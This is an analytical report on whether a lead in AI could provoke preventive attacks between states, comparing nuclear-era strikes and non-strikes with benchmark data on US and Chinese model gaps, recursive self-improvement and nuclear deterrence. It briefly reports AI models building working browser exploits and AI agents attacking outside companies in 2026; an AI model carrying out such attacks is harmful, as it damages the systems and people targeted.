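An air force commander told President Kennedy that a raid would destroy at most 90 percent of the known Soviet missiles in Cuba. Any missile left might have destroyed an American city, and the Soviet Union could also have retaliated against West Berlin. Kennedy chose a naval blockade instead. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles after he publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The deal did not stop the Soviet Union from building many more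 long-range missiles at home.

Kennedy risked nuclear war, as Rendall and colleagues note, but he chose a blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to back down. The Cuban missile crisis is therefore better evidence that a government might blockade or threaten a rival over AI than that it would bomb one.

#### The United States and China, 1963–64

Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb more than many of his advisers did. Fuhrmann reports that American options included attacking China's facilities with tactical nuclear weapons and sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy them, drawing on archival research by William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson. In July 1963 an American envoy tried to find out whether the Soviet Union would help stop China or tolerate American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

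After Kennedy's death, State Department analysts argued that a few Chinese bombs would not greatly change the balance of power, and that a raid would at best buy time. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation. China tested its first bomb a month later.

American intelligence had expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but China used enriched uranium. A raid could therefore have destroyed the suspected plutonium reactor without delaying the test. An attack on an AI project could fail for the same reason if the attacker bombed data centres but the rival's breakthrough came from a new algorithm.

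#### The Soviet Union and China, 1969

In March 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops fought over an island in a border river. China had tested a hydrogen bomb two years earlier but still had few ways of delivering it. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union attacked China's nuclear facilities. The United States did not give its approval.

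A successful attack might have kept China's arsenal small for years. But if some weapons survived, China could have used them, and the Soviet Union might have faced a long land war against a much larger population. The Soviet Union did not attack, and the two countries began border talks in October. Fuhrmann thinks the Soviet Union seriously considered an attack. Other scholars suspect that it was mainly trying to frighten China into negotiating, in which case war was less close than it appeared.

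### Israel's two raids

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osiraq, a research reactor that France had built for Iraq near Baghdad. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. International inspectors had access to the reactor, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought Saddam Hussein would use it to make several bombs and that Israel might not survive. Israel also needed to strike before the reactor started operating, because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material. Iraq was already at war with Iran and could do little in response.

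The raid stopped Iraq from ever using the reactor, but French engineers argued that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for bombs. After the raid, Iraq greatly expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, and by the Gulf War of 1991 it may have been only a few years from a bomb. Historians still disagree about whether the raid did more to delay an Iraqi bomb or to make Iraq try harder to build one.

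Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, which North Korea had helped to build, was not yet operating when Israel bombed it in September 2007. Israel kept quiet about the raid, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site, apparently to hide the evidence, and had not replaced the reactor when its government fell in 2024. This is the clearest success among these cases, although it is impossible to know how long the raid itself kept Syria from replacing the reactor, because the country was in a civil war for most of those seventeen years.

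Israel had first asked the United States to bomb the al-Kibar reactor. President George W. Bush later wrote, in a passage Fuhrmann quotes, that "the Air Force could destroy the target, no sweat". He declined because he expected a strong political reaction to an attack without warning. Israel attacked when the United States would not, perhaps because the reactor was much more threatening to a small neighbour than to the United States.

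### Iran, 2025–26

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States joined nine days later. Israel's government said that Iran would soon be able to build a bomb, but American intelligence agencies had told Congress in March that Iran was not building one. Retaliation looked less dangerous than it had a few years earlier, because Israel had badly weakened Iran's ally Hezbollah and damaged Iran's air defences.

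The campaign destroyed or badly damaged all but one of Iran's enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The exception was a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had never visited. The campaign also failed to eliminate Iran's uranium. The last verified stockpile, about 440 kilograms, was in tunnels at Isfahan that the bombing left structurally intact, according to Gerami's *Twice Bombed, Still Nuclear* (2026). With further enrichment, that uranium could be enough for as many as ten weapons.

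Israel also killed at least 14 nuclear scientists. Georgia Tech researchers who have studied such killings conclude that they may delay a programme but are unlikely to end it, and might make the country want the bomb more.

Early American estimates of the overall delay ranged from a few months to about two years. Eight months later, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked again. President Trump has said the purpose was to prevent an Iranian bomb, but he also urged Iranians to take over their government, and Gerami calls the attack a regime change operation. The second campaign is therefore a less clear case of a preventive attack on a nuclear programme than the first.

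Iran's response also changed. In 2025 it warned before firing missiles at an American base in Qatar, which helped end the fighting, but in 2026 it attacked American bases in several Gulf states without warning. The intense fighting wound down in April, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, but there was still no settlement in November.

That autumn, the head of the IAEA said there was no sign that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). But his inspectors could not confirm this on the ground. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. On 19 November, Iran was still refusing them access to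 the bombed sites, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

Seventeen months after the first attack, Iran had no known bomb. This might be because of the first campaign, the second, or a decision by Iran's leaders not to build one. The attacks also ended the near-daily inspections that might have helped show which. A state that sabotaged a rival's AI project could also struggle to tell what the sabotage had achieved if the rival responded by moving its work to secret sites.

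### Which conditions fit every case?

The table records what leaders seem to have believed at the time. American decisions about Syria have their own row because the United States and Israel responded differently to the same reactor.

| Case | Expected shift | Feasible strike | Fear of retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Large | No, sites unknown and few bombs | High, war in Europe | No attack, no delay |
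| US and Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962 | Large, though disputed | No, some missiles might survive | High, nuclear war | Blockade and a deal |
| US and China, 1963–64 | Large for Kennedy, smaller for later advisers | No, would only buy time | High, war with China | No attack, no delay |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Large | No, some weapons might survive | High, nuclear use and a land war | Threats, then talks |
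| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Large | Yes, one reactor | Low | Attack, net delay disputed |
| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Large | Yes, one reactor | Low | Attack, no new reactor by 2024 |
| US and Syria, 2007 | Small | Yes | Low, but feared a political reaction | No attack by the US |
| Israel, the US and Iran, 2025 | Large | Yes for the plants, no for the uranium | Low enough to accept | Attack, delay unknown, new war in 2026 |

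If the Iranian strike counts as feasible, then in every row of the table, states attacked when they expected a large shift in power, thought a strike would work and did not fear retaliation too much, and did not attack when any of these conditions was missing. A large expected shift was therefore not sufficient for an attack. It was present in every attack, but that is weak evidence that it is necessary, because the table includes only cases where someone feared that a rival would get nuclear weapons.

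The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because these cases cover only three of the eight possible combinations of the three yes-or-no conditions. Among the cases where leaders expected a large shift, a strike was feasible exactly when fear of retaliation was low. A rule that left out either of those two conditions would fit just as well, so we can't tell from the table which of them stopped the great powers.

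Changing one judgement can settle this in either direction:

- If a raid that destroyed 90 percent of the missiles in Cuba counts as feasible, a feasible strike and a large expected shift were not enough for an attack. Fear of retaliation then has to be part of the explanation.
- If the fear of Iranian retaliation in 2025 counts as high, states sometimes attack despite such fear. Feasibility then has to be part of the explanation.
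- If both judgements change, Cuba and Iran have the same three conditions but different outcomes, so no combination of the three fits every case.
- If Bush saw the Syrian reactor as a large threat, the United States and Israel had the same conditions in 2007 but made different choices. This change alone is enough to break every rule based on these three conditions.

Leaving out the case of the United States and Syria could remove the last problem. Monteiro and Debs (2014), in *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation*, identified potential attackers as the states that the country seeking the bomb saw as direct threats to its security. Israel clearly fits that description for Syria, but the United States might not. The result would then depend on the rule for choosing cases.

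Larger data sets also depend on judgements about which governments seriously considered an attack. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran Fuhrmann and Kreps's analysis with the original data and code and got the same estimate for the effect of earlier violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but not those judgements.

If both Cuba and Iran count as cases where a strike was feasible and fear of retaliation was high, the obvious remaining difference is that the Soviet Union could have retaliated with nuclear weapons. The United States and China can both do so today. The cases in the table most like theirs in this respect are Cuba in 1962 and China in 1969, and neither ended in an attack. A partial exception from outside the table is Iraq, which fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear site in 1991, when Israel probably had nuclear weapons. The missiles missed, and Iraq was already losing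 a war.

Katzke and Futerman think a nuclear-armed state might still risk a limited attack. One precedent for sabotage by hackers is Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, which destroyed about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2009 and 2010 without starting a war. Iran had no nuclear weapons, though, and took time to discover why its centrifuges were failing. A nuclear-armed country that expected sabotage might identify the attacker sooner and respond more forcefully.

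## How large are the gaps between AI developers, and what followed the largest jumps?

Nobody can measure a lead in AI directly, so researchers compare models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. The size of the gap they find depends on which benchmarks they choose.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year.

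Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 on 9 November 2026, beating the previous best of 169 by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The new record may already be out of date, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

### Who leads, and for how long?

GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

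These figures make the race between companies look closer than it was, because they count models and many of the changes were one OpenAI model replacing another. In Epoch's trend data, the lead passed between companies only nine times from February 2024 to June 2026. From September 2024, OpenAI held the lead for three stretches of six or seven months each, while Google's two stretches lasted 16 and 23 days. All the companies that led were American.

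Sometimes it is unclear from the data who is ahead. One Epoch page puts Claude Fable 5 above GPT-5.5 Pro (162.5 to 161.7), and another puts it slightly below (161.0 to 161.3). Different indices can disagree by much more. Bogaart and colleagues give a 99 percent probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the two as equal on its own index, though it found that Astra cost about 40 percent as much to run.

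### How far behind is China?

Epoch's scores give a rough estimate of how far Chinese models lag behind American ones. For each American model that set a record, the lag is the time until a Chinese model first scored at least as high.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking | 7 |
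| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5 |

China took an average of six and a half months to match each of the ten American record-setters from o1-mini to GPT-5.3 Codex. This average is probably too low, because it leaves out the models that China had not yet matched. GPT-5.4 Pro, for example, had gone unmatched for almost six months when Epoch collected the data on 1 September 2026. The figures for individual models are also imprecise, because a two-point error in a score equals about seven weeks of progress.

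The American lead at the end of August was about 5 points, with Fable 5 at 162.5 and Kimi K3 at 157.3. Astra's score of 167 would nearly double that lead.

Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. At 14 points a year, though, 8 points is about seven months of progress. The lag in months depends heavily on how it is measured. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it looked only five weeks behind, because o1 had passed R1's score five weeks earlier. But Chinese developers took seven months to match o1.

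The gap in computing power is much larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10 percent. If the American lead is only half a year despite this, then either extra computing power brings diminishing returns or Chinese developers learn a great deal from American work, or both.

### Was GPT-6 Astra a jump?

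Researchers can test for a jump by extending the earlier trend to the new model's release date and measuring how far the model scores above the trend line. Dividing that difference by the trend's slope converts it into months of progress.

The best score before Astra was Fable 5's 162.5, on 9 June 2026. Astra followed 86 days later, on 3 September. At 14 points a year, the expected rise was

14 × 86/365 ≈ 3.3 points

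The actual rise was about 4.5 points, to 167. The extra 1.2 points equal about one month of progress and are less than the 1.5-point difference between Epoch's two estimates for Fable 5. Epoch also calculates a range that should contain the next record score nine times out of ten. On 3 September the range was 162.0 to 170.8, so Astra's score was well inside it. Astra's later score of 169, which Epoch published after changing its statistical method, is also inside that range.

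Fable 5.2 is less clearly above Epoch's range. The trend reaches about 168 by 9 November, so a score of 174 is six points, or about five months, ahead. The top of the range for that date is about 173.9. But the range comes from Epoch's old method, and the new one moved the scores of strong models by about a point on average, which is enough to put Fable 5.2 either inside or above the range. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, also argues that the new scores depend on how Epoch treats perfect results.

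The high score could also be luck. Two models have set records since Epoch fitted the trend, and the chance that at least one would land above the range by luck is 1 − 0.95², or about 10 percent. Bogaart and colleagues call the score notable but "just one data point", and don't claim it as evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

#### The choice of trend

The clearest jump in the index came in 2024. By mid-December, the trend for models without reasoning had reached 134.3, and the top of its range was 139.2. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7, more than eight points above the trend, which is well over a year of progress at the old pace.

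o1 looks much less sudden against a different baseline. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, with growth of about 8 points a year before and 15 after. If we start from GPT-4 Turbo's 127.6 in April and add 15 points a year, the trend reaches 138 by mid-December, which puts o1 only about four months ahead of it.

#### The choice of measure

Astra's advance also looks very different on different tests.

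| Measure | Earlier model | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's index | 162.5 (Fable 5, June) | 167 |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Fable 5.1, September | Same score |
| OSWorld 2.0, computer use | 65.7% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 72.6%, in about half the time |
| ARC-AGI-3, same software for all models | 30% (Claude Opus 5, July) | 62.7% |

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5 percent. In under six months, the best like-for-like score rose to 62.7 percent, though Anthropic's Opus 5 had already made almost half of that gain. *GPT‑6 Astra* (Willison, 2026) cites a score of 99.9 percent, but Astra achieved that with software that used features designed by OpenAI, so it isn't comparable with the earlier results.

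Scores on a single test can rise this fast without a similar jump in general ability. If most of a test's tasks are about equally hard, a model slightly too weak for them fails nearly all of them, and a slightly stronger one passes many. An index that averages many tests smooths out such rises, but it could also hide a real jump in one dangerous skill.

For a government worried about cyberweapons, a model's cyber skill may matter more than its average capability. OpenAI calls Astra "a significant jump in cyber capabilities". In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had already exceeded the trend measured by the UK government's AI Security Institute on cyber tasks. Jim Mitre's "wonder weapon" would require only this sort of narrow jump.

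#### Jumps in older technologies

Large jumps have occurred in other technologies. Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), written for the research group AI Impacts, examined 37 technological trends and converted each jump into years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events were clearly worth more than a century of progress, and five more were worth between ten years and a century. Another 48 were at least ten years ahead of the best-guess trend, but the earlier data were too unclear for the researchers to count them as discontinuities. The study doesn't show how common jumps are in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain one.

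The ten largest jumps include the first nuclear weapons, which were worth thousands of years of progress in explosive power per kilogram. They were much less clearly an advance in explosive power per dollar, so the choice of measure mattered there too. The ten also include Germany's Paris Gun of 1918, which fired shells higher than anything before it. Germany still lost the war, so even a very large jump in capability does not necessarily shift the balance of power.

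AI Impacts' thresholds would be far too high for AI. Ten years of progress on Epoch's index would be 140 points, but only 120 points separate Fable 5.2 from the weakest 2023 model in Epoch's data. If rivals need about six months to catch up, a jump worth six months of progress could double a lead, so a sensible threshold for AI depends on how fast rivals can respond.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

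All these gaps are between models that outsiders can test, but a company may have a much better model that it has not released. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025, when it scored 147.1. If the announced version was about as good, OpenAI's best model was four points ahead of the best released model for almost four months.

Epoch's trend data contain no score for Mythos Preview, the model that caused the most alarm in the spring of 2026. Epoch's tables also list an unreleased mathematics system from Google DeepMind without a score. A foreign government that relied on public scores could easily underestimate the American lead. Chinese developers may also have unreleased models.

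### DeepSeek R1, January 2025

R1 narrowed the gap between DeepSeek and OpenAI. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, had scored 133.1 in late December 2024, and less than four weeks later R1 scored 139.7, three points below OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek had also reported that V3's final training run cost less than $6 million, which many people mistook for the cost of the whole project. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

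President Trump called DeepSeek's R1 a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it impressive and promised to bring some releases forward. OpenAI also said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models, a form of copying known as distillation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's progress was roughly in line with falling costs, and that this progress made export controls on chips more important.

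In April 2025 the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It reversed the restriction in July, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. China's leaders treated DeepSeek as a national success, and its founder attended a meeting with Xi Jinping in February 2025. That summer Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. The accusations of copying continued, and in February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities.

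Burdette and Demelash find that states are more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. R1 is a weak test of this finding because the United States had no such monopoly to lose. The US lead was also larger than the three points it appeared to be, since R1 was seven points behind o3.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic said Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious weaknesses in widely used software, and did not release it to the public. The company gave selected companies and software maintainers access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their own systems first. The US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve met the heads of large banks to discuss the risk.

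This is close to the situation Mitre had asked senators to imagine a year earlier. The public record shows no attack on Anthropic's data centres in response, and no sign that the United States used the model to coerce a rival. Either could have happened in secret, especially as a cyberattack.

Limiting access did not keep this kind of capability scarce for long. By November, Epoch's researchers had tested GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, in an offline experiment. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backwards from published fixes that had not yet reached users, which is easier than discovering an unknown weakness. The experiment suggests that a lead in cyber skills can shrink within months, but it doesn't establish that GLM 5.3 equals Mythos Preview, because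 the researchers couldn't get the same result with Chrome.

### GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules. The company initially released it to a limited set of organisations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use its full cyber abilities.

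Nine days after the release, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to coordinate the pace of AI progress and for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Eight weeks after the essay, Anthropic overtook Astra on Epoch's index.

Trump rejected new restrictions on AI. On 25 September, after he met Xi, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a series of talks with China. Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and Beijing calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The talks may have had little to do with Astra's capabilities, since AI agents had attacked outside companies that summer, which gave both governments another reason to talk.

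### Which claims do these episodes count against?

If all three episodes count as jumps, then a jump is not always enough to start a war. The episodes also count against the narrower claim that war follows whenever an AI advance alarms markets or governments. The known responses were export controls, limits on access, accusations and talks.

They say much less about the level of risk. By the method used earlier for ten quiet jumps, three are compatible at 95 percent confidence with a chance of war of up to

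1 − 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 63 percent per jump

Even this assumes all three cases are fair tests, and two of them may not be. R1 narrowed a gap, while Astra was a jump only on some measures and was released less than three months ago.

The absence of war after the largest jumps so far barely weakens the claim that a jump can trigger war when other conditions are in place. At least one of those conditions seems to have been missing, because neither government appears to have expected a large and lasting loss of power. The US allowed sales of the H200 to China eleven months after R1, which it would have been unlikely to do if it had expected Chinese AI to cause such a loss. Chinese leaders would have had little reason to turn down the H20 if they had expected to be dominated soon. These decisions are fairly good evidence that neither government saw a lead of a few months as decisive.

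None of the episodes involved a lead of several years, or one that keeps growing because AI does the research. Either kind of lead might change leaders' expectations.

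## Could a lead in AI give one actor lasting dominance?

A lead in AI can become lasting dominance only if it persists or grows, rivals fail to copy it, and its owner turns it into weapons or wealth. Those weapons or that wealth must then overcome the rivals' means of retaliation, which between great powers are nuclear weapons.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead could give one actor lasting dominance. Overpowering a rival may take a lead of many levels of capability. For example, a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Supporters of a race seem to assume instead that, at some level, AI lets its owner overpower everyone below that level, including a rival just one level behind.

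### How a lag in months becomes a gap in capability

Suppose capability means the length of the tasks a model can complete, and a follower reaches each of the leader's levels L months late. If capability doubles every D months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

| Capability doubles every | Follower's lag | Leader is ahead by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 4 months | 16 |
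| 1 month | 1 month | 2 |
| 1 week | 1 month | about 20 |

If a leader's AI can do two-day tasks when a follower's can do one-day tasks, a fourfold speedup in progress widens that gap to sixteen-day tasks against one-day tasks, provided the follower stays the same number of months behind. If the follower then cuts its lag to one month by stealing models, the leader's AI can again do tasks only twice as long as the follower's can. Theft helps less if progress keeps accelerating, as the last row shows.

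The gap between leader and follower takes time to widen. If a leader four months ahead speeds up from one doubling every four months to one every month, its advantage grows to about 6 times (2^2.5) after two months and 16 times after four. If the leader then reaches a ceiling, the follower reaches it four months later and the gap closes. A burst of rapid progress would therefore give the leader only a few months to do something its rivals could not undo.

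### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of months could be decisive depends on AI research speeding itself up. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought also expect this acceleration. They write, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that a century of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade if developers keep scaling up AI without collectively agreeing to slow down.

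Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain how this could work in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Forethought. Once AI can do all the research, making a model more efficient also adds research labor, because the same chips can run more copies of it. Those copies then make the next model more efficient. But improvements also get harder to find. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. After full automation, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1.

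Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else held research back, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. China's best models have been roughly half a year behind American ones. At ten times today's pace, a half-year lead would equal 70 points on Epoch's index, more than the 46 points between GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026.

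AI has not yet automated its own research. By Anthropic's count, which Chan and colleagues report, AI did 26 percent of the company's research and development in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1 percent in March. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much AI would have to help for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They assume that r is about 1, which means research effort has to double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress steady. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch's index, so a 4.5-point gain has to make research at least twice as productive, or roughly 15 percent more productive per point.

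The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic engineers reported in 2026 that AI had made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with a gain of 16 points since February 2025, when it was still doubtful whether AI helped programmers at all. Since 4^(1/16) is about 1.09, each point raised productivity by about 9 percent. They think the engineers very likely overestimated the benefit, which would make 9 percent too high.

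This is fairly good evidence that AI was not driving its own acceleration over the period as a whole, but weaker evidence about today. If the entire fourfold gain came from the last 8 points, each of those points added 19 percent, which is above the threshold, but if the true gain was only twofold, each added 9 percent, which is below it. The threshold is also uncertain. It drops to about 8 percent if r is 1.9, the top of the range in Chan and colleagues, and the estimate of 9 percent would then exceed it.

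An acceleration might also end quickly. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to improve some parts of the work much more than others, which could produce a "growth spurt". If two steps each used half the computing power needed to train a model, and AI eliminated the computing needed for one of them, training would be only twice as efficient. Chan and colleagues add that a large training run can take three months or more, though developers can also improve a model after training it.

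Progress may be fastest in fields such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answers. A leader could then be far ahead in cyberattacks but only slightly ahead in manufacturing.

### Can rivals copy the lead?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently stop a determined state from stealing a trained model. They cite a five-level security scale on which a company at level 5 could withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Most observers place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to get them to level 4 or 5. Rivals can also learn from published research, or train their own models on the leading model's answers, as OpenAI and Anthropic have accused DeepSeek of doing. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, catching up is easier than pushing ahead.

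But a thief gets only the model as it was on the day of the theft, and needs chips to run it. Suppose China stole an American model the day it was finished. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, so it could run about seven times as many equally capable copies. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched expert researchers at today's running costs, a single leading developer could run the equivalent of at least millions of them. Researchers duplicate each other's work, so seven times as many would make less than seven times as much progress, but the difference would still be large.

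A lead in chips is harder to copy than a lead in models, since factories and data centres take years to build. But a war over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's advanced chips, could end that lead by cutting off the leader as well as its rival.

Theft seems most likely to erase a lead early on. AI that is good at finding weaknesses in software can also help its owner repair them, so a leader far enough ahead might be able to lock thieves out. Rivals that could no longer copy the leader might turn to sabotage.

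### From models to weapons

James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that if an AI designed a brilliant drone swarm tomorrow, people would still have to set up factories and make thousands of small decisions about how to build and use it, often while disagreeing about what they wanted. He thinks the most important military effects may depend on who can use AI to make their arms industry radically more efficient, which probably has more to do with a country's government and society than with its models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and consider it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

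Slow procurement can hurt the defender as well. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold. By 2040, navies would have technology that nobody had expected before the end of the century, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. The fleet could be out of date as a deterrent before the United States had finished building it.

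Pimpale (2026) suggests in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that AI could also cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. He looks at the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development take 28 to 48 percent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 to 22 percent. Most of this pays for intellectual work that AI might do. The remaining 31 to 51 percent covers production and launches.

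Even if AI eliminated the first two costs, the total would fall only by a factor of two or three. A tenfold reduction would also require production and launches to become 68 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale argues that part of this cost is intellectual work too. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and testing. Large savings therefore seem plausible, but a tenfold reduction without better robots looks optimistic.

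The revenue from a lead can also help sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better models bring in more revenue, which buys chips and data for the next models. This already happens within companies. A country that benefited from this loop on a national scale could outspend its rivals on almost everything, including weapons.

### Would a nuclear-armed rival be safe?

North Korea has a tiny economy and about 7 percent as many people as the United States. Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another one. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads than North Korea, but it cannot safely invade the country and has failed to make it give up its weapons. Fearon concludes that even massive economic growth from AI would not enable a state to conquer a nuclear-armed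 rival.

Fearon compares wars before nuclear weapons to wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflicts between nuclear powers are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about what is at stake, so nuclear deterrence protects a country's survival better than its minor interests. Fearon accepts that AI might help a state seize marginal territory.

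Sam Winter-Levy makes a similar argument in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He thinks AI will not necessarily let one state dominate the others while nuclear deterrence holds, but could if it undermined deterrence.

#### One attempt, with no rehearsal

To escape retaliation, the leader would have to destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, stop the missiles that survived, or combine the two. Fearon thinks even superintelligence is unlikely to provide a reliable way to do this. Thousands of machines and people would have to work as planned on the first attempt, because no state can rehearse an attack on another's entire arsenal. AI might improve simulations of such an attack, but they would still depend on assumptions that nobody could test.

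In an invented example, a rival has 100 launchers with one missile each, and an attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. The chance of destroying all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If missile defence stops 90 percent of the surviving missiles, the chance that none gets through rises to 0.999^100, or about 90 percent.

Those odds might tempt some leaders, but a leader could not find out whether the figures behind them were right without attacking. If the true figures were 95 and 70 percent, the chance of escaping unharmed would be only 0.985^100, or about 22 percent. The calculation also treats failures as independent, but a single software flaw could ruin the whole operation.

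The rival would also respond. Fearon suggests using decoys, disconnecting command systems from outside networks and choosing attack routes at random, since no AI can predict a private coin toss. A desperate state might smuggle nuclear weapons into the leader's territory in advance. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, apparently in part because it is concerned about American defences.

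#### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Pimpale thinks nuclear arsenals have stayed safe because destroying them would cost too much, not because physics makes it impossible. Satellite radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine, and satellite lasers could detect a submarine up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones could then follow it. The same radar satellites could find mobile missile launchers on land. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could shoot down any missiles that survived a first strike.

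Pimpale also thinks AI could weaken the rival's warning and command systems. Hackers probably could not disable these systems, but they might confuse or delay them. Missiles fired from submarines on low trajectories could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes, leaving little time to react. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He estimates that an attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which might make leaders less reluctant to order one.

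His argument depends heavily on the price of defence. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, so a state can overwhelm its rival's defences by building more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000, the defender would have the advantage, but that is a hundredfold reduction. The tenfold reduction he suggests would only make interceptors as expensive as missiles. A leader with a much larger economy might still win at equal prices, but it would need time to build its defences before its rival could respond.

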